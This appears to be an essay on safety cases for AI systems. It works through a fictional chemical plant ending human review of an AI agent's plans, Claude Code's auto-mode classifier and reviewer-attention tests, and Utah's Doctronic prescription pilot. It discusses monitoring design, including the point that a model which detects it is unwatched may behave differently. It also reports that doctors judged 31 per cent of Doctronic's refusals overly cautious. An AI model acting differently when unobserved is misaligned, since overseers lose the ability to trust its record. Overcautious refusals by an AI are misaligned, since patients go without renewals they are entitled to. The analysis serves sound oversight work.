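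Lee and colleagues also address the difficulty of counting failures when there is no agreed set of right answers, as is the case for many AI tasks. Their case study concerns a government system that helps to evaluate tenders. Two experienced officials might reasonably rank the same bids differently, so disagreement with one of them is not clearly a failure. A developer can instead argue that the system is no worse than the existing process. This argument is useful, but nobody may have formally assessed the existing process either, and the comparison gives no failure rate to compare with a SIL target.

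They see AI safety cases moving towards justifying a system by what it does, and not only by what its designers intended. That makes operating data more important. It doesn't mean that operating data can support a safety argument alone, and their scheme doesn't require it to.

### A substitute for design evidence or a check on it

ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 use operating history to check an argument that the developer has already made on other grounds, whereas a proven-in-use claim uses it to replace missing design evidence. Checking an argument takes much less data than replacing that evidence. If a developer claims that a system has no more than 1 dangerous failure in 10 million hours, the upper limit for SIL 3, they would need 30 million failure-free hours to support the claim from operating history alone. But a single failure in the first 500,000 hours would cast serious doubt on it, because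 a system that met the claim would have less than a 5 per cent chance of failing so early.

Operating data can also be used to check a safety argument when the record is too poor to support a proven-in-use claim. Missing reports weaken a failure-free record, but each reported failure is still evidence against the safety claim. A failure in last month's version is a good reason to examine this month's, even if the old version's successful hours no longer count. AI systems get plenty of use, but developers update them often and receive incomplete failure reports, so they are better placed to use operating data to check a safety argument than to replace one.

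Monitoring a class III model after release can test the developer's reasons for believing it is safe enough, but a promise to monitor is not itself a good reason to believe this. Monitoring may also come too late for functions that rarely act. The owner of a single pressure vessel might first learn that the claim about the shutdown was wrong when the pressure rose and the inlet valve stayed open.

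A developer may also use operating history as a substitute for other evidence without acknowledging it in the safety case. For example, the developer might list tests, expert opinions and two years of successful use as three kinds of evidence, although the tests covered only easy cases and the experts based their opinions on the two years of use. An assessor can check for this by setting aside the operating history and everything derived from it. If the remaining evidence would still justify using the system, the history serves as a check. Otherwise it is a substitute, and the assessor should hold it to the full conditions for a proven-in-use claim.

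## A worked case: ending human review of an AI agent's plans

Suppose a chemical company uses an AI agent to propose changes to its equipment, such as a new reactor temperature, a different pump schedule or a revised alarm limit. An engineer reads every plan and either stops it or lets the control system carry it out. In eight months the agent has submitted 200,000 plans, and no harmful change has been carried out. Review is expensive, so the company wants to end it. (The company is fictional and its figures are illustrative.)

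Its argument is a proven-in-use claim in all but name. By the zero-failure formula, the rate of harmful plans at 95 per cent confidence is below:

3/200,000 = 1.5 in 100,000

The agent submits 300,000 plans a year, so this would mean at most 4.5 harmful changes a year. A manager might reasonably guess that the real number is lower.

### The agent's record and the reviewers' record

The arithmetic is correct, but the result applies to the agent and its reviewers working together, and the company proposes to remove the reviewers. Finding the agent's own rate requires counting the dangerous plans in the review log, those that would have caused harm or disabled a protection if an engineer had not stopped them. Suppose the log contains 40 such plans.

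| | Agent with reviewers | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plans in 200,000 | None known to have been carried out | 40 proposed |
| Estimated rate | Too few to estimate | 2 in 10,000 |
| Upper limit at 95% confidence | 1.5 in 100,000 | 2.6 in 10,000 |
| Dangerous changes in a year of 300,000 plans | At most 4.5 | About 60, at most 78 |

With 40 failures in the record instead of none, the multiplier in the formula rises from 3 to about 52. Dividing 52 by 200,000 gives 2.6 in 10,000, about 17 times the company's original figure. The Therac-20's interlocks hid its software faults in much the same way.

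The log is also evidence about the reviewers. If any dangerous plan they missed would have been discovered by now, they caught 40 out of 40, which puts their detection rate at 93 per cent or more, with 95 per cent confidence. But a missed plan may go undiscovered for a long time. If the agent raises the pressure at which a vessel's shutdown acts, nothing happens until the pressure next rises, perhaps once a year. A month after the change, there is only about an 8 per cent chance that anyone has had reason to notice it. The plant may already contain a few such changes, in which case the agent's true rate of dangerous plans is higher than 2 in 10,000.

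### The five conditions

"Proposing changes to equipment" is too broad to count as a defined function. It covers both rewording an alarm message and rewriting the logic that closes a valve. If most of the changes were reworded messages, the overall error rate could look low even if the agent often made errors in valve logic. The company would have to divide the work into classes and make a separate claim for each.

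The amount of use needed depends on the target, which the company has not set. Suppose it could tolerate one dangerous change every ten years, or 1 in 3 million plans. Even a flawless agent would need 9 million plans, or 30 years of use, to demonstrate that. This agent's estimated rate is 600 times the target, so if that rate held, further use would only make it more certain that the agent falls short.

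Ending review would change the operating conditions even if the plant and the mix of jobs stayed the same. Under review, each plan started from settings that an engineer had accepted, but without it, a wrong setting on Monday would become the starting point for Tuesday's plan. The staff who write requests for the agent may have got used to leaving out details because a reviewer would notice anything missing. A model that can detect whether anyone will read its plan may also behave differently when no one will.

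The configuration has probably changed too. If the company moved to the agent's current version two months ago, only about 50,000 of the 200,000 plans belong to it. Adding an instruction also creates a new configuration, whose count starts on the day of the change. A manager might say that 25 of the 40 dangerous plans came from one misunderstanding about which way certain valves fail, and that a new instruction has fixed it. That may well be true, but the company can't exclude the old configuration's failures while still counting its successes.

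The failure records also have a gap. Suppose engineers sent another 1,500 plans back for correction without noting why. If 2 per cent of those were dangerous, that adds 30 dangerous plans and raises the agent's rate to 3.5 in 10,000. Some of the 40 may also have been harmless plans that a cautious engineer misjudged. A second engineer should therefore re-examine both the stopped plans and a sample of the approved ones, because re-examining the stopped plans alone can only make the agent look better.

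### A claim the company could defend

The full claim fails, but the company can make a decent one for part of the work. Suppose its engineers look for plans whose effects are small and easy to undo. They settle on temporary changes to ordinary control settings, within ranges they have already approved, on vessels that have a separate shutdown system. Each change reverses itself after eight hours unless an engineer confirms it. Of the 200,000 plans in the log, 60,000 fit this description, and none of those was among the 40 dangerous ones.

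They can't simply count those 60,000 plans as evidence, because they already knew the results when they chose the class. If someone sorted all the plans at random into 20 equal classes, each would contain two dangerous plans on average, and two or three classes would contain none by luck. Luck is an implausible explanation here, since 60,000 plans at the agent's average rate would include 12 dangerous ones. Still, several versions of the agent produced these plans, so the old log is best used for choosing which classes to investigate.

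The company therefore freezes the agent, writes down the class, and keeps reviewing every plan for another eight months. This produces 60,000 new plans in the class. During that time, a manager slips in 59 dangerous plans that engineers have written for the purpose, and the reviewers stop all of them, so they catch at least 95 per cent of plans like those. If the reviewers find no dangerous plans by the agent, the limit on its rate is:

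3/(0.95 × 60,000) = 1 in 19,000

At 90,000 plans a year in this class, that is at most about 4.7 dangerous plans a year, with a combined confidence of at least 90 per cent.

A simple program outside the agent has to decide which plans belong to the class, because a faulty agent could put a dangerous plan in it. The program compares each requested setting with a table of limits, confirms that the vessel's shutdown system is in service, and starts the eight-hour timer. It contains no AI, so engineers can specify, review and test it in the ordinary way. It can't recognise when a permitted setting is wrong for the day's conditions, for example because a filter is blocked, so the agent's record has to cover that kind of mistake.

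In the worst case, 4.7 such mistakes a year should each lead to a rise in pressure that the shutdown system then has to stop. If the company has 600 vessels, each with one demand a year on its shutdown system, 4.7 extra demands are an increase of less than 1 per cent. The shutdown systems still provide the protection, so the agent's record only has to show that it will not make them act much more often. This assumes the mistakes are spread out. An agent that misunderstands something may repeat the error on every vessel in one afternoon, so the checking program should also limit how many vessels can change in a day.

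Engineers then continue to review a random sample of plans. A separate program chooses the sample after the agent has submitted each plan, so that nothing in the task can reveal which plans somebody will read. Suppose an unnoticed change in the plant raises the agent's rate to 1 dangerous plan in 1,000. Reviewers would need to read about 3,000 plans for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a dangerous one. This would take eight months with a 5 per cent sample, and the control system would carry out nearly 60 dangerous plans in that time, compared with about three in less than a month with a 50 per cent sample. The company should therefore start near 50 per cent and gradually come down to 5 per cent, while watching for unexplained demands on the shutdown systems.

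If anyone changes the model, its instructions or its tools, the count goes back to zero and full review of the class resumes. Collecting another 60,000 plans would take eight months, even with the new version running alongside the old one. In practice, the agent could be changed only about once a year.

The other 210,000 plans a year stay under full review. All 40 dangerous plans came from that part of the work.

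### Cost, delay and reviewers who do not read

The company's managers will probably be disappointed by this, and they can reasonably object that review is expensive. At five minutes a plan and $80 an hour, reading 300,000 plans takes 25,000 hours and costs $2 million a year. It stops about 60 dangerous plans, at roughly $33,000 each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the average dangerous plan would cost if carried out, and $33,000 is a small sum in a chemical plant.

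The objection succeeds in the narrow class. Review there takes 7,500 hours a year and stops at most 4.7 dangerous plans, so each plan stopped costs at least $128,000. The table of limits and the shutdown systems have already reduced the damage such plans could do. Reviewing only a 5 per cent sample saves about 7,100 hours a year.

Delay is a more awkward problem. Software developers already complain about it, and Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes human oversight as the bottleneck once an agent's sessions last for hours or run in parallel. In a plant, waiting can also be dangerous, for example if a pump overheats while a plan to slow it down awaits review. The company should count such cases as carefully as it counts dangerous plans. If there are many, it can review urgent plans first and let a conventional controller move equipment to a predefined safe state without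 waiting for approval. Most plans are presumably not urgent, and if a plan to save steam waits four hours, the company loses only four hours of savings.

The managers' best objection is that reviewers approve plans without reading them, so ending review would lose very little. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, provides good evidence for this. It used to ask users to approve each command by default, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that they had been approving 97 per cent of the requests. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing these requests, for most individual and team subscribers, with an automatic classifier that allows safe commands and blocks risky ones.

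Anthropic also tested how attentive people are. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests refused about 5 per cent of the time. The testers were working in a test environment and had less to lose than they would on their own projects, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

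Adding human review to the classifier would hardly have helped. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so the two together would have caught 89.6 per cent.

If the chemical company's reviewers were as inattentive as these testers, the case for ending review would be weaker. The 40 plans they stopped would be 13.6 per cent of the dangerous plans the agent proposed, so it would have proposed about 290, and the control system would have carried out about 250 of them. The resulting damage would either have gone unnoticed or not have happened yet. The company can't argue both that its reviewers catch almost nothing and that the agent proposed only 40 dangerous plans.

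People may well read plans more carefully than single commands. Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it showed them, although many of those rejections were probably about taste rather than danger. The 59 planted plans would directly measure how well the company's own reviewers perform. If the reviewers did badly, the company should find a better check before it ends human review.

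Anthropic based its argument for the change on tests rather than on a clean record. It put human review and the classifier that replaced it through the same test, and had outside companies attack the classifier. In tests by the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier at first missed 12 per cent of synthetic attacks, and Anthropic reduced this to 7 per cent. If the classifier blocks the agent three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and changes to a chemical plant surely belong in the same category.

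### Prescription renewals in Utah

Many users relax their supervision of an agent because it has worked well for them, without the documented assessment that a prior-use claim requires. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action more often than new users did, and interpreted the gradual shift as "a steady accumulation of trust" (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, reproduced in The Greek Courier, 2026). Experienced users still watched the agent, and interrupted it more often during complex tasks, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

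Since January 2026, Utah has waived some of its rules so that an AI system made by Doctronic can renew prescriptions. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets a formal schedule for reducing human review as the number of patients grows. Doctors check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal afterwards. From then on, they check 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

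| | Utah's agreement | The limited claim for the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Renewing about 190 listed drugs, with no new prescriptions or controlled substances | Temporary changes to control settings within approved ranges |
| Cases checked in advance | 250 patients | 60,000 plans |
| Pass mark | Measures listed, but no numbers | Fewer than 1 dangerous plan in 19,000 |
| Later checks | All of the next 1,000 patients, then 5–10% of renewals | About 50% of plans, falling to 5% |
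| After an update | No restart of the count | Count returns to zero |

Utah's arrangement is better than a bare appeal to experience because the function is well defined and the agreement requires a log of every decision. Its weak point is the amount of use. If the system made no mistakes with the first 250 patients, its error rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The drugs fall into nine classes, from eye drops to anticoagulants, so each class would average only 28 patients, too few to rule out an error rate of 10 per cent even if the system made no mistakes. Fortune (2026) reported the threshold as 250 renewals in each category of medication, which would be considerably better.

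Doctronic says in its proposal, which forms part of the agreement, that its system has handled more than 14 million chats. Those chats gave people health information, so they are experience with a different function from renewing prescriptions. Renewing a prescription safely depends on details, such as the current dose, that may never come up in a general conversation about symptoms.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that nobody had notified the office of a serious safety incident. A clinician still had to authorise every renewal then, so the record covered the combined performance of the system and the clinicians, as in the chemical plant. The state seems to have understood this. When Utah's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to stop, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026)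 replied that it was operating safely because a doctor reviewed every decision. That was a reasonable answer to the board, but it gives no grounds for expecting the system to be safe without that review.

The separate figures for the AI are less reassuring. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals the system recommended in the first five months. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and in 97 per cent of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. But a second opinion sought only after a disagreement can only raise the agreement rate. To find out how often the first doctor approved an unwise renewal, the company would also have to send some of the approved renewals to a second doctor.

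Doctors also judged 31 per cent of the system's refusals overly cautious, and one of Doctronic's founders said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That might be sensible, but wrongly approving a renewal is the mistake that can hurt somebody, and the agreement would let cases from before the change keep counting.

Mistakes will get harder to detect as the doctors withdraw. Some of the listed drugs require blood tests. Researchers quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) point out that public documents do not show whether the system has access to the results. A patient who takes the wrong dose of a thyroid drug may feel unwell months later and go to a doctor who has never heard of Doctronic. The state has begun its own review of the company's data, using ten volunteer clinicians.

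From January to September, according to Nonalgorithmic, the system received 2,317 requests and completed fewer than 600. Both reviewing doctors disagreed with it on safety grounds in 13 of the renewals they checked. If those 13 were among the completed requests, the disagreement rate is more than 2 per cent, or over 200 in every 10,000 renewals. A disputed renewal would not necessarily harm anyone, but under the final phase of the agreement, at least nine in ten such renewals would go to the pharmacy without any doctor being asked to check them.
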